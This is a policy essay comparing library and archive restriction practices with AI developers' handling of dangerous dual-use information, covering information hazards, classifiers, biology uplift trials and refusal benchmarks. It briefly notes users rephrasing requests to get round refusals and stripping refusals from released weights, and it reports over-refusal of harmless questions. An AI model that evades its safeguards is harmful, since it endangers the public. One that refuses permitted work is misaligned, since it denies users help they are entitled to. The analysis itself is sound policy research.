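# What restricted collections in libraries and archives can teach AI policy on dangerous information

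## How libraries and archives restrict material, and why AI developers face a similar problem

A restricted collection is material that a library or archive keeps but does not give to every reader on request. It might contain hospital files, police records, letters that a family has sealed for thirty years, or government papers still marked secret. Staff decide what goes into it, who may read it and on what conditions, and when to lift the restrictions.

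Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now make similar decisions. A model's answer to a question about viruses might help someone make a dangerous one or help a laboratory develop a vaccine. An answer about a flaw in hospital software might help an attacker or the hospital's own security team. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Librarians and archivists have made decisions about access for much longer than AI developers, and they have left a record of what went wrong.

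### Published copies and unique records

Libraries mostly hold published works that other libraries usually hold too, while archives mostly hold records that exist in only one place. The Society of American Archivists, in *What Are Archives and How Do They Differ from Libraries?*, gives the example of a library book that borrowers wear out, which the library replaces with another copy, whereas nobody could replace a historic figure's handwritten diary if it wore out the same way. Libraries and archives overlap a good deal, since many libraries have an archive department.

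Library and archival materials also originate differently. *Archives, Public Records, and Records Management* summarises a 1993 account by Sue McKemmish, which describes library materials as products written for publication. Archival records accumulate as a by-product of people and organisations going about their business. A person who appears in a police file never agreed to publication and may not know that the file exists.

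T. R. Schellenberg, whose 1956 textbook trained more than one generation of American archivists, made uniqueness central to the distinction. O'Toole (1994) shows in *On the Idea of Uniqueness* that Schellenberg's test was looser than the word suggests. Information counted as unique if a reader could not find it elsewhere "in as complete and as usable a form", so a record could qualify even when most of its facts were available in scattered places.

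These differences help explain why the two professions came to think differently about restriction. When a public library locks up a novel, a determined reader can often get it from a bookshop or the next town, so the lock does little to keep people from reading it. When an archive closes its only copy of a file, the closure does keep people from reading it, and may also be the reason the file survives. Bridges and colleagues wrote in 1993 that "without reasonable restrictions, many records creators would opt for destruction rather than preservation", a passage the Society of American Archivists quotes in its dictionary entry *access restriction*.

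Campbell (2014), in *Reexamining the Origins of the Adoption of the ALA's Library Bill*, uses the historian Evelyn Geller's three periods to describe how American librarians' views on censorship changed. The founders of the American Library Association, established in 1876, mostly believed librarians should act as moral censors. Between 1900 and 1922, librarians often kept controversial books on closed shelves as a compromise between demands to restrict them and demands to have them. From 1923, freedom to read became a professional value, and in 1939 the association adopted its Library Bill of Rights. Its current rules, in *Restricted Access to Library Materials*, treat restriction by content as censorship.

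Archivists also start from a presumption of openness, but they expect exceptions and try to keep them narrow. The International Council on Archives' *Technical Guidance on Managing Archives with Restrictions* (2014) calls for restrictions that are clear and limited in scope and duration. Trudy Huskamp Peterson, who chaired the group that wrote the guidance, states in *Principles of Access to Archives* (2024) that no restriction lasts forever.

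In 2019 a committee of the Society of American Archivists surveyed the society's members about restrictions. Katrina Windon and Lydia Tang wrote up the results in an article that Blanchard-O'Brien (2022) announced for the *Journal of Contemporary Archival Studies*. According to its abstract, restricted collections existed across the field, and archivists differed in how they tracked restrictions and lifted expired ones. The profession had no comprehensive standard for privacy and restrictions, so archivists relied on a mix of guidelines, legal precedents and advice from colleagues. AI developers therefore can't take a complete set of rules from archives.

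### The usual grounds for restriction

Authority to close a record comes from legislation, from the institution's own policy or from a donor. Some restrictions cover a type of information, such as medical details of living people, wherever it appears in the collection. Others cover only one donor's papers.

Privacy is the first ground listed on the International Council on Archives' sample withdrawal sheet, the form an archivist leaves in a file in place of a removed document. The Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics* calls for particular care towards people who had no say in creating or keeping the records about them. What counts as private varies by country. Peterson describes a 2009 Russian case in which police arrested a researcher and the archivist who had given him records about ethnic Germans deported to the gulags. The charge was violating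 "personal and family secrets", and the case depended on what those words meant.

Donors can set their own terms, and the results are sometimes hard to defend. Between 1946 and 1948, a doctor from the US Public Health Service led experiments in Guatemala intended to infect soldiers and prisoners with syphilis and gonorrhoea. When he left the government, he took the records with him, treating them as personal property. Peterson recounts that the doctor gave them to a university in Pennsylvania in 1990 and controlled access to them until he died.

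Governments keep military, diplomatic and intelligence records secret, and outsiders can seldom check whether a particular closure is justified. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. When the islands later set up a tribunal to compensate the victims, the tribunal needed American records to establish what had happened. US officials declassified thousands of pages but withheld other documents in part or in full, and the tribunal began paying claims with incomplete information.

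Statutes and court orders require other closures. In the United States, federal laws protect students' records and patients' health information. A country may also let an adopted person see their adoption file but close it to everyone else.

With sacred and community material, the authority to decide on access lies partly outside the institution. The Society of American Archivists' *Guidelines on Access to Research Materials in Archives and Special Collections Libraries* (2020) include tribal law and cultural stewardship among the accepted reasons for restriction. Under the society's code of ethics, which recognises that giving access to specialised knowledge can cause "irreparable harm", archivists should not copy or circulate material that a community has designated as sensitive without that community's express permission.

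Obscenity has been a problem mainly for libraries. US tariff law once barred the import of "immoral articles", including books, and customs clerks decided which books were immoral. In the debates of 1929 and 1930, Senator Reed Smoot argued that it was better for a few classics to suffer than for indecent books to flood the country. Senator Bronson Cutting replied that no official was competent to decide what Americans should read. Campbell reports that under the law that followed, a federal court decided whether a book was obscene. The American Library Association's board thought this was somewhat better than leaving the decision to a customs official.

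The risk of theft and damage justifies limits on handling an object, whatever its content. If an item is closed only because it is fragile, the 2020 guidelines advise giving readers the contents in another format.

Instructions for causing harm are a small part of the material that libraries and archives restrict. The sample withdrawal sheet lists seven grounds for withholding material: privacy, legal orders, personnel information, investigations, business secrets, confidential decision-making and national security. None specifically covers dangerous technical knowledge. An archivist who found a workable weapon design in a donated box would have to restrict it under national security or a particular statute. The closest wording in the sample policy is about investigation files, where it protects confidential police techniques and people's safety.

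Archives have therefore tested their procedures for deciding, recording and reviewing closures far more than their judgement about which facts in biology or computing are dangerous. Most privacy closures are no longer needed once the person concerned has died, whereas a method for making a pathogen more contagious may stay dangerous for as long as people can catch it.

### Information hazards

AI researchers now call this kind of risk an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, although that can also do damage.

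The definition covers two different situations. A leaked psychiatric record harms the patient as soon as an employer or neighbour reads it, whereas a bomb design harms nobody until someone builds the bomb. Archival restrictions deal mostly with the first kind of harm, while AI developers' rules on biology and computer security deal mostly with the second.

Two of Bostrom's types are especially useful here. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to particularly potent information, even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, and Bostrom argues that directing them to the few best ones saves them much of the search.

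Locking up the only copy of a document can control a data hazard. It is much less effective against an attention hazard and may create one, because an adversary who notices the lock can infer that the contents are valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to restrict it. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm without weighing them against its benefits, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. He also warns that secrecy policies have often served the people who hold the secrets.

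### How a model withholds an answer

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, first on a vast body of text and then on examples of good and bad answers. Before training, the developer can remove dangerous documents from the text, though a capable model may still work out part of what is missing. During later training, the developer can reward the model for refusing certain requests. Users sometimes find wordings that get round this, and heavy-handed training produces over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless questions as well. Once the model is trained, the developer can run classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers and block any they classify as dangerous. The developer can also limit who uses the model, or run a trusted access scheme, which gives approved users capabilities or answers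 withheld from the public. Developers commonly combine several of these methods, since each has gaps.

### Shelves, catalogue and librarian in one system

An archive controls restricted material at several points. The International Council on Archives recommends keeping closed records in a separate room, a caged area or locked shelving, and telling only the staff who have to fetch them exactly where they are. The finding aid, the archive's public description of its holdings, lists closed files but must not reveal sensitive information in them. If every word of a title is sensitive, the entry says only that the title is restricted. The council also prefers that the people who review closed files not also help readers, because they may accidentally reveal what they have read. If one control fails, the others can still work, so a reader who learns from a careless entry that a file exists still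 has not seen the file.

An AI model combines the functions of a library's shelves, catalogue and reference librarian. The same weights are used to store information, find it from a vague description, explain it at the user's level and answer follow-up questions. An archive reader has to identify a file before requesting it, but a model's user can describe a problem without knowing the name of a technique and get the name, the method and help when the method fails.

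Schellenberg's loose test of uniqueness fits this situation well, because a model's answer may be more complete and usable than any single published source, even if every fact in it is already in print. Testing is needed in each subject to measure how much the model adds to what a person could find without it.

An archivist can also remove one page and leave the rest of the file in place. A trained model has no equivalent page, so its developer has to write rules for a whole class of possible answers. Nobody has yet seen most of those answers, and users can phrase their questions in endless ways.

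The setting is different too. Archives ask readers to show identification, and a member of staff is usually in the room. A widely used model answers millions of people in private, with no staff present. A badly written rule fails the same way for everyone who asks. But a classifier can check every request, which no archive's staff could do.

The comparison is weakest when copies of a model leave the developer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake for every user by retraining the model or adding a classifier. In this respect, the model is like an archive's single copy of a document. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Released weights are more like a published book, so an archivist's methods of restricting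 access would do little to control them.

Unless they release everything, the developer of a new model and the archivist with a sensitive box must both decide what to disclose, to whom, and with how much friction. Friction is the time, effort or exposure added to getting information that is not forbidden outright. Each decision affects the others. An archive that checks its readers carefully can show them more, and a short delay or a requirement to give one's name may be enough for material that does not need to be closed.

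## Starting from openness: the librarians' case against restriction

American librarians oppose restriction more firmly than archivists do. The American Library Association holds that a library should never keep a work from readers because of its content. It argues partly from principle and partly from the poor record of locked collections, and anyone who wants an AI model to refuse questions has to answer that case.

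### The American Library Association's rules

Under the first two articles of the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights*, a library should not exclude a work from its collection because of the author's origin, background or views, or remove one because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". The association explains how to apply these articles in a set of official interpretations, most of which it revised in 2025.

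The American Library Association's interpretation on restricted access, amended on 29 May 2025, covers locked cases, "adults only" sections, special labels and similar barriers. The association recognises that libraries may use them to protect fragile items, prevent theft or obey the law. It calls them censorship when libraries use them because a subject is controversial, unusual or sensitive. Even a catalogue note marking a title as restricted counts as a barrier, because readers may be embarrassed to ask for the title.

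When a library hands over certain books only on request, the people who most need a book about sexual health, or about leaving a violent partner, may be the least willing to ask a stranger for it. The library can still say that it has banned nothing, and the arrangement can look harmless to staff because they never hear from the people who don't ask.

The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems*, also from 2025, distinguishes labels that help readers find things, such as a "mystery" sticker or a Dewey number, from "prejudicial" labels that warn them off. Shelving the marked books separately, or making readers ask staff for them, has the same effect even when the staff mean well. The association objects that such a library assumes it knows what is appropriate for its readers, who have a right to form their own opinions. *Censorship by Altering Library Resources* also forbids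 cutting or covering passages.

A library's closest equivalent to an AI developer's classifier is an internet filter, which blocks web pages on its computers. US law may require filters in libraries that take certain public funds. In its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, the association says it cannot recommend filters because their bad effects are well documented. Where a library uses one anyway, readers should be able to ask for a page to be unblocked, with little delay and respect for their privacy.

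### The archivists' default

Archivists share the presumption of openness but allow narrow exceptions. Under the principles of access that Peterson's working group drafted and the International Council on Archives adopted in August 2012, the archives of public bodies are open unless an exception in law covers them. Archivists try to limit restrictions to those the law imposes and to cases where a specific harm temporarily outweighs the benefit of disclosure. Each restriction should last for a stated period or until a stated event, such as a person's death. Archivists also oppose attempts to close information that an institution has already made public.

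The two professions disagree about whether to announce a restriction. The librarians' association treats a "restricted" note as a barrier. The archivists' council gives readers a right to know that a closed item exists, and asks archivists to add the reason and a review date if they can do so without revealing the protected information. The note is of no use to a librarian who should not be restricting the book in the first place. But an archivist who has to close a medical file owes readers an honest account of the closure. AI developers are in the archivist's position, since all but the most permissive of them restrict some answers.

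### Three locked collections

The French national library in Paris began marking obscene books with the shelfmark *Enfer*, meaning "Hell", in 1844, starting with 150 books. Marie-Françoise Quignard, an honorary curator there, writes in an essay for the publisher Gale (2021) that much of the collection's growth came from seizures. In 1865 and 1866 the library added 330 seized volumes, about half of them from the home of one collector, Alfred Bégis, who sued to get his books back and lost. The series had reached about 1,800 shelfmark numbers by 1969, when the library stopped adding to it. Until 1977 a reader needed a very good reason and the permission of the library's director-general to see the books.

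According to Quignard, the library never condemned a book solely for its politics or religion. But some of the books it condemned for their sexual content were also political. The Enfer held a satire on the Regent of France disguised as a love story, and an obscene 1791 pamphlet about Marie-Antoinette.

The library also kept restricting erotic texts after most had become legal. *Arcane Erotica and National 'Patrimony'* (Moore, 2012) notes that most erotic texts were legal to produce, sell and read in France between 1871 and 1940, although the state regulated how shops sold them. Throughout that period, the library kept its own copies hard to reach and left them out of its catalogue. In 1913 the poet Guillaume Apollinaire and two colleagues published their own catalogue, which sold 1,500 copies in three years. Only a tiny group of scholars used the collection itself, so the secrecy had drawn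 far more attention to the books than ordinary shelving would have.

In London, the British Museum kept its erotica in the Private Case. Nobody recorded when this began, but the encyclopedia article *Private Case* places it between 1836 and 1870. Many of the books were legal, but Moore, following the scholar Naomi Salaman, says the museum did not want to be seen encouraging people to read pornography. Readers had to write to ask whether a particular title was in the Private Case, and could then apply to see it, giving their reasons. Moore argues that in both Paris and London this favoured educated men of the right class.

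The journalist Peter Fryer attacked the system in a 1966 book. "No book is out of place in a national library," he wrote, as quoted by Daniel Tsang in another essay for Gale. According to a reviewer in The Spectator (1966), Fryer also wanted the museum to list a separate group of suppressed books, which it had locked away for libel, attacks on the Royal Family or reasons of state security. During the 1970s, librarians reviewed the Private Case and moved about a third of it to the general collection because they decided those books no longer offended public morals. In 2019 Rare Book Monthly reported that the British Library, which had inherited the collection, had digitised it.

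The Library of Congress had a restricted collection called Delta by 1936 and kept it until 1964. Melissa Adler describes it in *State Censorship*, a Literary Hub extract from a 2017 book. Customs and postal officials seized much of the material and passed it to the library. The collection held pornography, but also books on homosexuality and birth control, and novels such as *Ulysses* and *Lolita*. Staff locked up some items because they thought them harmful and others because readers might steal or damage them, but they stamped the books with the same Greek letter whatever the reason. The library's published histories did not mention the collection.

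Government officials could still use the Delta collection. In August 1963 the library lent seven publications from it to a congressman who was promoting a bill to stop an early gay rights group from raising money. Citizens who might have wanted to answer him had much less access to the collection.

American librarians were also reacting to political campaigns. Around 1950, groups including the Sons of the American Revolution asked libraries to label communist works and keep them apart from other books. The association adopted its first statement against labelling in July 1951. The following year a member of Congress proposed a bill requiring the Library of Congress to mark all its "subversive" holdings and send other libraries a list, but it failed.

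These histories are strong evidence that the grounds for restriction become outdated. All three libraries eventually gave up most of their special controls, usually long after the public could buy similar books in shops. The evidence that the grounds expand to cover other subjects is more mixed. The Enfer grew roughly twelvefold because officials seized more books and publishers deposited more, but its stated ground stayed much the same. Delta, a collection associated with obscenity, is the better example of expansion because it took in works on birth control and marriage.

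Locking books up was also the only realistic way to save some of them from destruction, a benefit that critics tend to overlook. A director of the Paris library made sure that customs officers sent him seized prints and books that they might otherwise have destroyed. Staff at the Library of Congress burned much of the material they decided not to keep.

### Whether the rule covers instructions for mass harm

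The association's ban on restricting by content, taken literally, would protect a weapons manual as fully as a novel, but the reasons it gives do not cover the manual. They concern a reader's right to form opinions, and the articles of the Library Bill of Rights refer to views, background and doctrine. Someone who asks for a working method of making a virus more contagious wants the ability to do something, and the people who might die as a result have no say.

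Refusing to lend a published book usually achieves little because readers can get it elsewhere. A model's tailored help may be hard to find elsewhere, and if it is, withholding it may prevent harm.

Authors Alliance's essay *Library and Archives 101* (2026) opposes libraries setting conditions on how AI companies use their collections. It argues that libraries should supply material and leave misuse to other institutions. A library does not turn away a student with a history of poor citation, because editors and universities can deal with plagiarism. This division of labour depends on someone being able to correct the harm afterwards, which a journal can do by retracting an article but nobody can do after an epidemic.

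The same author accepts exceptions in archives, such as collections so sensitive that any access could physically endanger living people, and defends controls proportionate to an identifiable harm. The essay objects to restrictions on whole categories of use regardless of the material. That view is compatible with a narrow rule against step-by-step help with mass-casualty weapons, but not with a rule against discussing virology.

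Librarians reply, with good reason, that exceptions grow, because whoever drafts a narrow exception does not control the people who apply it later. Officials who set out to stop pornography ended up restricting advice on contraception, and a ban on dangerous biology could similarly extend to vaccine research or the history of germ warfare. AI makes restrictions easier to expand. A locked shelf takes up space and staff time, and the official in charge of Delta complained bitterly about the work, whereas adding another subject to a classifier takes very little work.

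Incentives probably push the same way. A harmful answer can put a developer in the news, while a student who gets a needless refusal just gives up. Commercial pressure partly offsets this, since customers dislike a model that refuses their requests. But customers complain only about the refusals they notice, and a vague or incomplete answer is hard to recognise as a refusal.

The danger that an exception will grow is a strong reason to fix its limits in advance and check them, but a weaker reason to have no exception. Readers lost something real when a library wrongly locked up a novel, but later staff could unlock it. No later decision can take back a method for causing mass death once a model has given it out. This asymmetry holds only where the possible harm is both very large and irreversible, so it doesn't justify refusing questions about sex, drug use or extremist politics, which are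 much closer to what the three libraries locked away.

### Whether a company's refusal is censorship

The objection is legally weak because the First Amendment restrains the American government, not a private company that declines to answer a question. Few people would call a publisher a censor for turning down a manuscript. If one model refuses a request, the user can try another or go to a library.

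Librarians define censorship more broadly than the law does. The American Library Association's list of those who might censor a work by altering it includes commercial vendors and even library users. Librarians judge censorship by its effect on the reader, which depends on how many other sources the reader has.

Users who are refused by one AI model may have few alternatives. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* describes AI development as controlled by a small number of companies whose incentives do not align with intellectual freedom or the public good. If those companies face the same critics and copy each other's rules, a question that one model refuses will often be refused by the others too, leaving the user in much the same position as a reader in a town with one library.

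Concentration does not make every shared refusal wrong. If every large developer declines to help someone grow a pathogen, the restriction is working as intended. But concentration makes a mistaken refusal more harmful, because no competitor corrects it. A developer that answers a large share of the public's questions therefore needs better reasons for refusing than a small one does. If such a developer refuses to explain one side of a political dispute, that is censorship in the librarians' sense, whoever owns the model.

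The *ALA Intellectual Freedom Committee Report to Council* (2025) proposed a policy against government actions that make people afraid to read, learn or express themselves. An AI developer that drops a subject because an official has threatened the company is no longer making a private editorial choice. If it published such requests from officials, where the law allows, users could at least see whose decision it was.

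### What a disclosure policy can take from the librarians

A developer can adopt the presumption of openness without the ban on every restriction by content. The burden of proof then falls on whoever proposes a restriction. They should have to name the harm, the people it would fall on and the kind of answer that would contribute to it, and explain why the harm outweighs what other users would lose. If nobody can do this, the model answers. The proposer need not show that a disaster has already happened, because waiting for one would be too late for the worst harms. But discomfort with a subject or worry about how an answer would look, like the British Museum's worry about its own image, is not enough to justify a restriction.

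AI policy should also adopt the librarians' ban on restricting by topic or viewpoint. A rule may stop a model from supplying a working protocol for making influenza more contagious, but it should leave the model free to explain how influenza spreads and to set out the arguments for and against research that makes viruses more dangerous. Supporters and opponents of that research should get equally full answers.

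Developers can test for this. The American Library Association advises libraries to review AI search tools when they install them, after major changes and on a regular schedule, looking for topics or viewpoints that the tools make harder to find. A developer could review its model's refusals in the same way, by asking it matched questions from opposing political positions and comparing the results. The review should include the warnings that the model attaches to its answers, because a moral warning on a lawful subject works much like the labels that librarians have opposed since 1951.

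There is no sharp line between a topic and a method, since an explanation of how a virus spreads becomes a set of instructions once it is detailed enough. A ban on topic-based rules does not set a limit on detail, but it requires the developer to leave the subject open and argue about the level of detail, where evidence can help.

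## Deciding what is dangerous enough to restrict

Archivists cannot read every page they hold, just as AI developers cannot read every answer their models might give, so both have to decide where to look for dangerous material. They then have to decide whether what they find could do enough harm to justify withholding it. Archivists have a written procedure for this. US officials had to make similar judgements quickly after September 2001, when they searched public collections for anything that might help terrorists.

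### How archivists screen a file

Archivists decide which records to restrict through a process that the International Council on Archives calls access review. They start a review when a reader asks for material that the archive has never opened, or when enough time has passed that most of a closed group of records no longer needs protection.

The archivist first lists the laws, policies and donor terms that apply, then estimates the risk from the records' origin, subject, age and format. Recent investigation files and current photographs of military bases need screening, but nineteenth-century enlistment papers and photographs of forests do not. If a file follows a standard form, the archivist checks the places where sensitive details usually appear and skims the rest.

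When an archivist finds something sensitive, they check whether it still needs to be restricted. A press cutting or a transcript of an open court hearing may prove that the information is already legally public. If there are enough staff, a second archivist then examines every item the first proposed to close, but only spot-checks the items proposed for release.

A developer can copy the search by risk almost unchanged by testing its model far more heavily on virology and software flaws than on medieval history. The second check catches needless closures well, but in the most dangerous subjects, where a mistaken release is irreversible, a developer should check proposed releases as fully as proposed closures.

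The rule about public information also needs care, because it depends on whether information is legally public. A stolen document posted online is not legally public, but an attacker can still read it. An AI developer needs to know how easily a person could get the same help elsewhere if the model refused.

### The removals after September 2001

On 5 October 2001 the US Geological Survey asked for the destruction of a CD-ROM about the country's large public water supplies. The disc gave the latitude and longitude of the water intake pipes, according to The Badger Herald (2002). It was in 335 depository libraries, which hold government-owned publications for public use. A week later the Government Printing Office, which distributes those publications, told all 335 to destroy their copies.

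Such recalls were rare. The Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002) counts 20 recalls among the 230,019 titles the office had distributed since the 1995 financial year, most often because a title was wrong or out of date. The office had no legal power to refuse an agency's request, so only the agency that wanted the disc destroyed judged whether it was dangerous.

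A Geological Survey spokesman told the newspaper that there were "a thousand legitimate uses for that data", but that the agency did not want to offer it "on a silver platter". He had a point, since information that takes a week to assemble is less useful to an attacker than the same information on one disc. But he did not say how hard the coordinates were to find elsewhere, or what legitimate users would lose.

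In 2004 the Justice Department asked libraries to destroy five public documents, including the text of two federal statutes. It withdrew the request after the American Library Association protested (Democracy Now!, *Justice Dept Rescinds Order to Destroy Docs*, 2004).

The National Archives ran a much larger programme. From November 2001 its staff looked for "records of concern", which an internal memo sensibly defined as "relatively current, accurate and detailed information" about important facilities and a few other subjects. The archives' public notice, *Access to Archival Materials in the Context of Concern about Terrorism*, said that withdrawing a file might be necessary "in rare cases".

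By March 2007, when the Associated Press obtained the progress reports, archivists had withdrawn about 1.1 million pages. They had removed some entire boxes without significant review. Steve Tilley, who oversaw the work, said that staff lacked the time and sometimes the expertise to review the records more closely. They withdrew about 200,000 pages of naval plans on microfilm without going through each document. They also withdrew part of a collection on a Texas river authority that included papers 114 years old.

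The list of subjects had also grown, from six categories to ten by early 2002. One of the ten was material that could be useful to terrorists, which sets no limit. Officials admitted that they had withdrawn many records that the public should be able to see. But archivists had identified up to 625 million pages that the programme might affect, and they removed fewer than one in 500. Some of what they removed was plausibly dangerous, including wartime studies of biological weapons. Staff emails also show that they tried to limit removals.

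A separate set of withdrawals allows a better estimate of the error rate. Since 1999, the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies had been rechecking open files for secrets released by mistake, and they had removed at least 25,315 records from public access. The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's secrecy watchdog, examined 1,353 of them. Its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that 64% of the sample clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The CIA had withdrawn some unclassified papers to disguise which ones it cared about.

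The auditors were testing for a legal standard of secrecy, so their figures don't measure how many records would have helped an attacker. They found that even a correct withdrawal often achieved little when the record had appeared elsewhere, and could draw attention to the record. They thought the most serious fault was that the agencies had no common standards for the work.

### RAND's tests of usefulness, uniqueness and public benefit

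In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined federal maps, charts and location data and proposed a standard for restricting them. An intelligence agency paid for the study, and its partner was the Geological Survey, which had recalled the water disc.

They proposed three tests, applied in order. An official first asks whether the information would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. If it would, the official asks whether the attacker could readily get it from another source or by visiting the target. Only if the information is both useful and hard to get elsewhere does the official weigh the security gained by restricting it against what the public would lose.

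The team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that looked likely to be sensitive. Fewer than 6% of these seemed useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1%, or at most six datasets, seemed both useful and unique. None was so critical that an attacker could not have acted without it. The team also found similar information in more than 300 sources outside the federal government. For example, the position of one oil platform off California appeared on a federal map, a commercial nautical chart and a county map.

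Attackers can find a target's location almost anywhere, but planning an assault takes current details of its layout and guards, which are much scarcer. RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* explains that attackers would probably get those details by watching the site or talking to people who know it. The RAND team made an exception for data that reveal a little-known weak point, such as a choke point in a power grid.

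Some of the removals after 2001 may have been justified, since agencies had already taken down or password-protected the few datasets that were both useful and unique. The study therefore supports restricting those few and leaving the rest public. The last test still required judgement, because the researchers knew of no accepted way to value public access.

### Instructions that anyone can find

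Bomb-making instructions are useful to an attacker but widely available. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. Congress asked the Justice Department what instructions the public could get, whether criminals had used them, and how far the Constitution protected them.

The Department of Justice (1997) looked at books and pamphlets as well as the internet. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the department concluded that bomb-making manuals were readily available, that criminals had used them and would again, and that existing law left gaps.

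Congress responded in 1999 by making it a crime to teach or distribute such instructions while intending that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient plans to. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law doesn't cover a library that lends a chemistry book to a stranger, because the library has no such intent or knowledge.

The department considered the manuals dangerous, but they were so common that banning them would have burdened explosives makers and curious readers while leaving criminals many other copies. A developer can likewise distinguish between how dangerous information is and how widely available it is. A model may explain the general chemistry of explosives to anyone, but if a user says that he means to blow up his neighbour's house, it should refuse to give him even facts that any library holds.

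### What a model adds to a book

A model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a library book cannot do. To find out how much such help matters, developers try to measure uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

One indirect measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Human experts average 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about 61%, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release.

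The experts' score looks low partly because each question lists several statements and requires picking out all the correct ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but couldn't ask a colleague, as a working virologist would. SecureBio tested the model with its biological classifiers switched off and left refused questions out of the score, so the 61% measures the model's ability rather than what the public can get from it. The score also doesn't show that a beginner could turn the model's answers into a working experiment.

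### Trials with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question, held in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

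The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But with nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

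Computer-based work gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 beginners answer hard biology questions or write programs for biological problems, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison. The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. However, this trial was smaller, and most of its tests required only an answer on a screen.

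*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that people learn only by practice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial, which is that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. A 2026 model recommended the correct materials and method where an earlier one had got both wrong.

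If bad advice was part of the reason for the null result, a developer in late 2026 can't rely on that result. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the best way to settle the matter. A repeat by a group other than SecureBio would be especially valuable, because much of the evidence that models help a great deal comes from SecureBio, whose staff helped write the virology test, Zhang's study and the reanalysis.

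*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that results also depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks. The usual subjects are beginners, but people with some university biology may gain more because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers define in advance what counts as too much uplift. Its criteria include how often users succeed and whether the scenario involves a weapon that could cause at least 100 casualties.

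The choice of comparison matters just as much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, a model that people could already use, rather than with the internet alone. In its small trial, participants tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Those with Beam scored lower than those with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing a new model with those already available is the right way to judge what one more release adds. But if every developer relies on this comparison, each model could pass by being only slightly more helpful than the last, then become the baseline for the next. The total increase could be large even though no single release caused it. Developers should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet and no AI.

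### Sorting questions by danger

A developer that has decided to restrict some biology must still specify which questions to restrict. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 test questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of review and receive unanimous approval.

The questions fall into three sets. The 249 in "Catastrophe Avoidance" cover the narrow range of knowledge most relevant to a mass-casualty attack, and the specialists think a model should refuse to answer them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research methods that a model should explain only to verified scientists. The remaining 144, called "Related Biology", are harmless and should always be answered, though many deliberately come close to dangerous topics.

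The team put the questions to 52 models from ten developers. Of the 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly refused 5.6%, the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest. Only ten of these questions drew consistent refusals from every model. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were mostly on questions near the boundary between harmless and harmful.

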